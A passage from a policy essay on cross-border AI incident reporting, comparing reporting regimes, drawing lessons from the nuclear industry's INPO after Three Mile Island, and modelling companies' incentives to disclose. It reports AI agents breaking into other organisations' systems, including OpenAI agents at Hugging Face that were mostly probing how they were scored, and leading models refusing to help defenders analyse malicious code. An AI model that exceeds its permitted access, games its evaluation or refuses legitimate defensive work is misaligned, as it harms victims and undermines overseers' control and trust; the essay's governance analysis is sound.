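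The institutes can also cause incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute published an account of a containment failure in its own testing in the summer of 2026. Publishing it set a good precedent for a government body, but the failure shows that an institute can't always be the neutral party. If an institute's agents broke into a foreign system, someone else would have to investigate.

In 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria covering details such as the system, the harm and the people affected. It would help Australia and the United States record the Medicare breach in the same way. But it is a voluntary template, with no deadline and nobody on duty to receive an urgent report. The OECD also classifies events that could plausibly have led to harm, but didn't, as "hazards" rather than incidents. Officials could spend time deciding which category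 fits a break-in that exposed no personal data.

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published a comparison of 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the work, with contributors from several countries. They found that fewer than 30% of the countries, so at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and that there were clear gaps in exchanging information and holding exercises across borders. The assessment uses public information up to the end of August, so it would miss confidential channels and anything that governments set up in response to the Medicare breach. Qiao and colleagues also warn against treating it as a ranking.

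China does have binding reporting rules for cybersecurity incidents in general. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report a sufficiently serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. These deadlines are much shorter than California's 15 days. Operators that took reasonable precautions and reported promptly can receive lighter penalties or none. But the rules cover harm to networks in China, and the reports go to Chinese authorities. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into an Australian portal, the rules would not clearly require anyone to tell Australia.

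| Arrangement | Binding? | Would it have required a warning to Australia? |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | Yes, for its parties | No, it covers help with criminal investigations |
| Network of AI institutes | No | No |
| OECD framework | No | No |
| China's incident rules | Yes, in China | No |
| Australia's planned law | It would be | Yes, if it covers foreign developers |
| Manchester Compact | Not as proposed | Perhaps, depending on the text |

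The Manchester Compact is the most ambitious of these plans. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed it on 30 November 2026 and wants to negotiate it during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place to start because the United States, China and Australia all belong to it. But it works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding, so a member that disliked strict disclosure could weaken the text or ignore it.

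A broad compact might also take years to agree. The incident provisions could move faster if Britain negotiated them separately, and Australia would be an obvious partner because PM&C says the country is already working on common global standards for incident reporting. Each government could name one office that answers at any hour. A developer that discovered its agent in somebody else's system would have 72 hours to tell the offices of its own government and the victim's government. The first notice would give the times, the addresses and the files the agent touched, and the developer would have to keep the transcript and model until both governments agreed to release them. Governments could exchange contact details without a treaty and test them in an exercise, but the deadline and the duty to keep evidence would need national laws.

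## Cooperation without an agreed goal: nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

A deadline for warning other countries is harder to negotiate because the parties want different things from it, and the same is true of any body set up to handle incidents. AI developers want to fix faults without giving evidence to people who might sue them. Victims want a prompt warning, security agencies want to know whether a foreign government was involved, and safety researchers want to learn whether anyone can reliably control the models. Rival states want to hear about each other's failures while hiding their own. Yet US nuclear operators built a lasting safety body after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when Americans disagreed bitterly about whether nuclear power should exist.

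### One break-in, several conclusions

Kahn and Forlini (2026) collected reactions from researchers, executives and politicians in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, the day after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done at Hugging Face. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the attack clear evidence that society doesn't yet know how to build such agents safely. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher at IANS Research, suspected a more ordinary failure of controls in OpenAI's testing lab and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again. An incident body should mainly study models if Hobbhahn is right, and mainly inspect laboratories if Williams is.

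Some safety advocates think frontier development should stop, and they would value an incident body mainly for the evidence it could give governments. A developer that expects every report to be used in a campaign to shut it down will report as little as possible.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, complained that leading American models had refused to help during the attack, because requests to analyse malicious code look much like requests to write it. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that it could run on its own servers. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded from this that the United States should support open models good enough to replace Chinese ones. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict open models with strong hacking abilities, and argued that governments would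 then have to help defend the people who lost access to them.

Politicians disagreed too. Rep. Casar wanted mandatory testing, mandatory disclosure and international cooperation. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, had earlier accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would hold back smaller rivals. Anyone who shares that suspicion will probably see an incident body the same way.

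Good investigations can settle some of these disagreements. METR's team found that the agents were mostly trying to work out how OpenAI scored them, which changed which fixes made sense. But no investigation can settle how much risk the public should accept, or whether American companies should slow down while Chinese ones carry on. An incident body would have to work while people still disagreed about those questions.

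### Afraid of each other's accidents

On 28 March 1979, part of the reactor core melted at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania after equipment failed and operators misread what was happening. Little radiation escaped, but the accident badly damaged public trust. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) reports that utilities cancelled 100 planned plants afterwards, though rising costs and weak demand for electricity had already led them to cancel many orders.

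The operators realised that the public would not distinguish a careful utility from a careless one, so another accident anywhere could ruin them all. William Lee of Duke Power explained this to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in March 1980, saying, "We now clearly understand our interdependence." Lee also said the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation" and had learned that this was a mistake, according to the transcript in the commission's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980).

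A presidential commission on the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. In December 1979, less than nine months after the accident, the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit based in Atlanta. By the following March, 54 of the roughly 64 eligible companies had paid their dues and none had refused. INPO's first president was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine.

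INPO's founders only had to agree that each of them wanted the others to run their plants well. They did not have to agree on how many plants the country needed, or win over the critics of nuclear power. INPO also stayed out of lobbying. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, considered this essential. It advised those companies to keep any safety institute separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for them.

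### Grades in a private room

When the commission studied it, INPO inspected each nuclear site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third were employees of other plants who joined for a single inspection. Nobody could inspect their own employer. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site watching people work and testing operators on a simulator, and then wrote its report.

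INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in private and read out every grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, in front of all the attendees, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. One chief executive, quoted by the Deepwater Horizon commission, said the private meeting made all the industry's leaders concentrate on whoever was doing badly.

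Poor grades also cost utilities money, because the insurer they jointly own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges lower premiums for plants with better grades. The insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight, and no utility has ever tried to do without INPO. The founders wanted to make membership a condition of insurance from the start, but they delayed it because their lawyers warned that it might break antitrust law.

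| Question | INPO |
|---|---|
| Who runs it? | A nonprofit whose board consists of senior utility executives |
| Who pays? | The utilities, according to how many reactors they own |
| What triggers it? | Regular inspections, and significant events at any plant |
| What can it compel? | Nothing by law, but leaving could cost a utility its insurance |
| Who sees the evidence? | Utilities and their insurer; the regulator's inspectors may read reports on site |
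| What is published? | Almost nothing about individual plants |
| Who checks it? | Its board and industry review groups, and to some extent the regulator |
| What follows? | Help, peer pressure, higher premiums, and a call to the regulator in serious cases |

INPO's own pressure can fail, so its ability to call in the regulator matters a great deal. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting serious problems at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where employees had been sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but the plant kept running until March 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered it to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

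INPO pressed the owner of Peach Bottom in private for more than two years without success. Its criticism proved decisive only after the regulator had closed the plant, though the Deepwater Horizon commission treats the case as the one that established INPO's authority. The commission also describes what can happen without such a regulator. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later, during the financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

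### Did INPO make plants safer?

The industry's record has improved a lot. The commission reports far fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents since the 1980s. Between 2007 and 2014, the typical American reactor could deliver about 91% of its maximum output, according to Ellis (2015) in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*. Ellis used to run INPO and is not a neutral source, but Rees, an outsider who drew on more than 100 interviews for *Hostages of Each Other*, also considered the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

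It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. After Three Mile Island the NRC also tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and utilities learned that a reliable plant earns more. Every US nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no US non-members for comparison.

INPO also missed at least one very serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant during the years it was leaking. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both bodies of inspecting some plants too gently, and has asked whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

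INPO probably helped. Its inspectors could look for weaknesses that broke no rule, and a chief executive can't easily ignore 25 peers who could all suffer from the next accident. But the evidence supports peer inspection combined with a strong regulator, and there is little evidence of how peer inspection would do alone.

### What the public could not read

In March 1980 INPO's president told the NRC that inspection results would become part of the public record. Lee qualified this, saying that each utility would decide whether to publish, but that every utility Lee had spoken to intended to do so. A decade later the reports were confidential, and INPO was defending that policy in court.

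GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that on about 12 occasions in two years the NRC had decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In one case, NRC staff were drafting a notice about wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants and dropped it when INPO's warning came out. The utilities still got the information but the public did not, which INPO's founders had probably not foreseen. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

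INPO told GAO that publicity would make plant staff less open and utilities more defensive. It argued that a company facing public criticism concentrates on proving that it meets the legal minimum, whereas INPO wanted companies to exceed it. This is plausible and fits the experience of pilots who report to NASA.

The courts eventually sided with INPO. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for copies of INPO's reports on significant events. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit ruled seven to four that the agency could withhold commercial information that a company had provided voluntarily and would not normally publish. The majority held that this applied even though the NRC could have compelled the plants to hand over the reports. The same reasoning would probably protect an AI company's voluntary reports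 to a federal agency.

Keeping INPO's analysis confidential was easier to justify because utilities also had to report significant events directly to the NRC, and those public reports contained the basic facts. The United States has no such public record for AI. A confidential group of AI developers would therefore keep much more from the public than INPO did, even if it copied INPO's rules exactly.

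### Which conditions AI companies share

AI companies resemble the utilities in some useful ways. There are only a few frontier developers, they have plenty of money, and a disaster at one could bring strict regulation for all. They also employ most of the people who understand the technology, which leaves few experts for an outside body to hire. INPO dealt with the same shortage by borrowing experts and paying its own staff industry salaries. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor, and frontier developers could easily afford that much.

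Competition is the biggest difference. In 1979 most utilities had a region to themselves, so a utility in Georgia lost nothing by helping one in Ohio. Ellis also points out that the plants used almost identical technology and had few trade secrets. AI companies compete for the same customers worldwide, and their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. An inspector on loan from Google who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would still know what they had learned there after returning to Google.

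The utilities weren't always so cooperative. People who worked in the industry before Three Mile Island told Rees that each company had behaved like an "island unto itself", so the accident and INPO produced some of the solidarity that critics say AI lacks. The Hugging Face break-in has not yet had the same effect. Three Mile Island's owner lost a nearly new reactor, whereas OpenAI launched its next major model less than two months after the break-in.

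INPO could also put pressure on plant operators through a regulator that could close a plant and an insurer that could refuse to cover it. AI companies face neither. Companies that rent out computing power could in theory take the insurer's place by requiring developers to join a safety body, but three of the largest, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models themselves.

Even INPO has trouble recruiting newcomers. In April, Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) reported that several nuclear start-ups were reluctant to join. In July, TerraPower became the first company developing an advanced reactor to join, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). A start-up with no plant running has less to lose from someone else's accident than an established operator does, and more reason to resent the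 dues. New AI developers would probably feel the same about a similar body, which might not invite Chinese developers to join.

### Five companies and a choice

Suppose five AI companies each have incidents they could disclose. To illustrate the incentives with invented numbers, say that disclosure harms a company by 5 units, mostly through legal risk and embarrassment. Each company gains 2 units from every other company's disclosure, because it can look for the same weakness in its own systems.

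If all five companies disclose, each gains 8 from the other four's reports and loses 5 by disclosing, for a net gain of 3. If nobody discloses, each gets 0, so all five would prefer full disclosure to none. But if anyone can read the reports, a company that hides its incidents still learns from the others and avoids losing 5. Each company is therefore better off hiding, whatever the others do, so nobody discloses.

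Now suppose that only companies that disclose can read the reports. A company that hides gets 0, and a company that discloses gets 2 for each other company that discloses, minus 5. It loses 1 if two others disclose and gains 1 if three do. So either all five disclose or none do, because no company wants to be among the first. If one company refuses for reasons of its own, the remaining four still gain 1 each. If two refuse, the other three would lose 1 each by disclosing, so they stop too.

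A fine changes the choice for a company acting alone. If a company that hides an incident has a 40% chance of a fine of 15, hiding costs 6 on average. Disclosing costs 5, so the company does better by disclosing, even when nobody else does and everyone can read the reports.

| Other companies disclosing | Disclose | Hide, open reports | Hide, reports for disclosers only | Hide, open reports and a fine |
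|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

The fine works only if the chance of being caught is above one in three. At 30% the expected fine is 4.5, less than the disclosure cost of 5, so with reports open to everyone a company does better by hiding an incident. This is a problem for AI, because Services Australia apparently didn't notice that an agent had broken into its portal. A weak fine can still help to start a club. With a 30% chance of being caught and reports open only to disclosers, a company benefits from joining once just one other discloses. Legal protection helps too. If a safe harbour cut the cost of disclosure from 5 to 3, a club without any fine would need two other disclosers instead of three. If lawsuits pushed the cost above 8, every company would be worse off even if all of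 them joined.

The model does not require the five companies to share goals or care about safety for its own sake. But it gives no value to warning victims such as Hugging Face, so a closed group could suit all five companies and still fail everyone else. The model also assumes honest reports, but a company might disclose something trivial to get in and hide the rest. INPO reduced that problem by sending inspectors. Finally, a company that profits from its rivals' accidents has a further reason not to help them, which the utilities rarely had.

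### Agreeing on the goal first

The most obvious response to the conflict of aims is to settle it before building anything, because a body's purpose affects nearly every decision about its design. Confidentiality makes sense if the aim is to repair faults, but the findings have to be public if the aim is to help the public decide whether development should continue. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that the choice between strict law and voluntary schemes should depend on the reason for acting and on how dangerous people think AI is.

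Agreement may never come. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, find a "fundamental misalignment" among the main players that better summits or clearer principles won't fix. The United States and China put national advantage first, and even allies disagree about basic facts. Waiting for agreement would also deprive everyone of reliable accounts of what AI agents have done, the evidence most likely to change the minds of people who disagree about how dangerous agents are.

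### Agreeing on procedures and leaving the ends open

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has written since the 1990s about what he calls incompletely theorised agreements, in which people agree on a practice but disagree about the reasons for it. For example, one person may want to protect an endangered species for its own sake, another for the sake of future medicines, and a third out of religious duty. All three can support the same law without settling who is right. Sunstein thinks courts and legislatures depend on such agreements, partly because nobody has to give up their deepest convictions to reach one.

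People with different goals could support a rule that developers must keep transcripts for a year. Engineers would use the transcripts to find the fault, and prosecutors would use them to establish who was responsible. A security agency could use them to rule out a foreign attacker, and an advocate of stopping development could use them as evidence. Telling victims promptly and giving each incident a single public name could win support from an equally varied group.

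Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how such rules last. She examined shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that local people had managed for generations without selling them or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for instance, a rule from 1517 let families send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to check and didn't require the villagers to agree on anything else.

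Ostrom found that long-lived arrangements tended to have eight features. Everyone knows who belongs and what they share. The rules suit local conditions, and the people bound by them can help to change them. Members, or monitors who answer to them, watch for cheating. Penalties start small and increase. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, the government respects their right to organise, and large systems consist of smaller ones that fit together. INPO has most of these features. Its members share a public reputation that any one of them could ruin, they inspect one another, and penalties for poor performance start with embarrassment at a meeting, long before a shutdown.

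But Ostrom deliberately excluded cases in which the users of a resource could do major harm to outsiders. A family that overgrazed the pasture at Törbel mainly hurt other villagers, whereas an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers hurts people who never joined any arrangement. A body that AI companies designed for themselves might satisfy all eight conditions and still neglect those people, so keeping victims and the public informed would not be enough, and they would need seats on its board.

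The strongest objection is that procedures are never quite neutral. If the parties leave the purpose open, whoever supplies the money and the experts will gradually decide it. INPO's founders expected to publish their results, but within about a decade INPO was in court to keep its reports secret. Someone who wants AI development to stop might add that a respectable incident body, even one whose investigators were all honest, would make continued development look safe. Procedural agreement is still the most practical of the four answers, but it should include a fixed rule on publication from the start, because the parties' interests differ most over what to publish.

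### Preparing now and acting after a crisis

Chatham House proposes drafting agreements now and adopting them when a disaster makes further delay unacceptable. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks, and the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, led to stronger national cyber agencies. INPO, the first computer emergency team and the treaty on early warning of nuclear accidents also followed serious incidents.

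Crises produce good rules more reliably when somebody has drafted the rules in advance. Chatham House cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. The United States had led the drafting years earlier, so governments could move quickly once they were willing. A draft for AI would set the scope and main duties, include parts that governments could adapt to the crisis, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement. Governments could leave disputes about enforcement, cost and sovereignty until they were ready to bring the agreement into force.

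This is good advice, and drafting takes little work. But a plan that takes effect only after a crisis can't protect against that crisis, and some AI disasters might leave little chance to learn from them. The historical cases are also a biased sample, since people remember the disasters that produced institutions and forget the many that produced only a hearing. Three Mile Island frightened a whole industry without killing anyone, but we can't count on the next AI disaster being as mild.

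A crisis also favours whoever has a draft ready, which may be a government that wants more surveillance or a company that wants fewer competitors. Drafts should be made public in advance, so that critics can find self-serving provisions before anyone is in a hurry. If the United States and China suspected each other of causing the disaster, each might also refuse to share evidence just when a joint investigation mattered most.

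### Imposing the body by law

A law doesn't need the companies' agreement. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American schemes for making companies adopt security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They expect government-enforced standards for AI to achieve the most security and compliance, at the highest cost to industry. They expect less from conditions in government contracts, and least from an industry-run certificate, because companies could stay out. They studied how to protect AI systems from theft and misuse, but the same reasoning should apply to disclosure. In the five-company model, only the fine made a company disclose when no other company did.

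Other proposals combine law and self-regulation. According to Kahn and Forlini, the White House was considering an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a similar scheme that would be voluntary at first and become compulsory once its safety assessments had proved reliable. Such a body would be closer to the arrangement between INPO and the NRC than a purely voluntary club would be, provided that a real regulator backed it.

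The best argument against a legal body is that the industry or the government may capture it. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the NRC of letting known safety problems persist for years and said it lacked both the resources and the commitment to do its job. The Project is a watchdog group with a strong point of view, but it was criticising the regulator that gives INPO its force. Specialists who met in February 2026 warned of pressure from a different source. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026) reports their view that the previous year's developments had together challenged the NRC's independence, and that INPO could speak up in its defence.

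An AI body would be especially vulnerable in its first years. It would have to hire from the companies it investigated, and nobody would yet know what a normal investigation looked like. Large developers could steer it towards rules that only they could afford, as Sacks feared. A government could use its reports against foreign rivals or open models and go easy on favoured companies. Its staff and the companies used to dealing with it would resist any change.

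Congress could limit the damage by giving the body a narrow job at first, such as establishing the facts of each incident and publishing them by a deadline. It could also reserve seats for people from outside the industry and have the body's authority expire after five years, which would force a vote on whether it still served the public. But expiry dates can end useful arrangements as well as ones the industry has captured. The law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats had support from much of industry, but it lapsed in September 2025.
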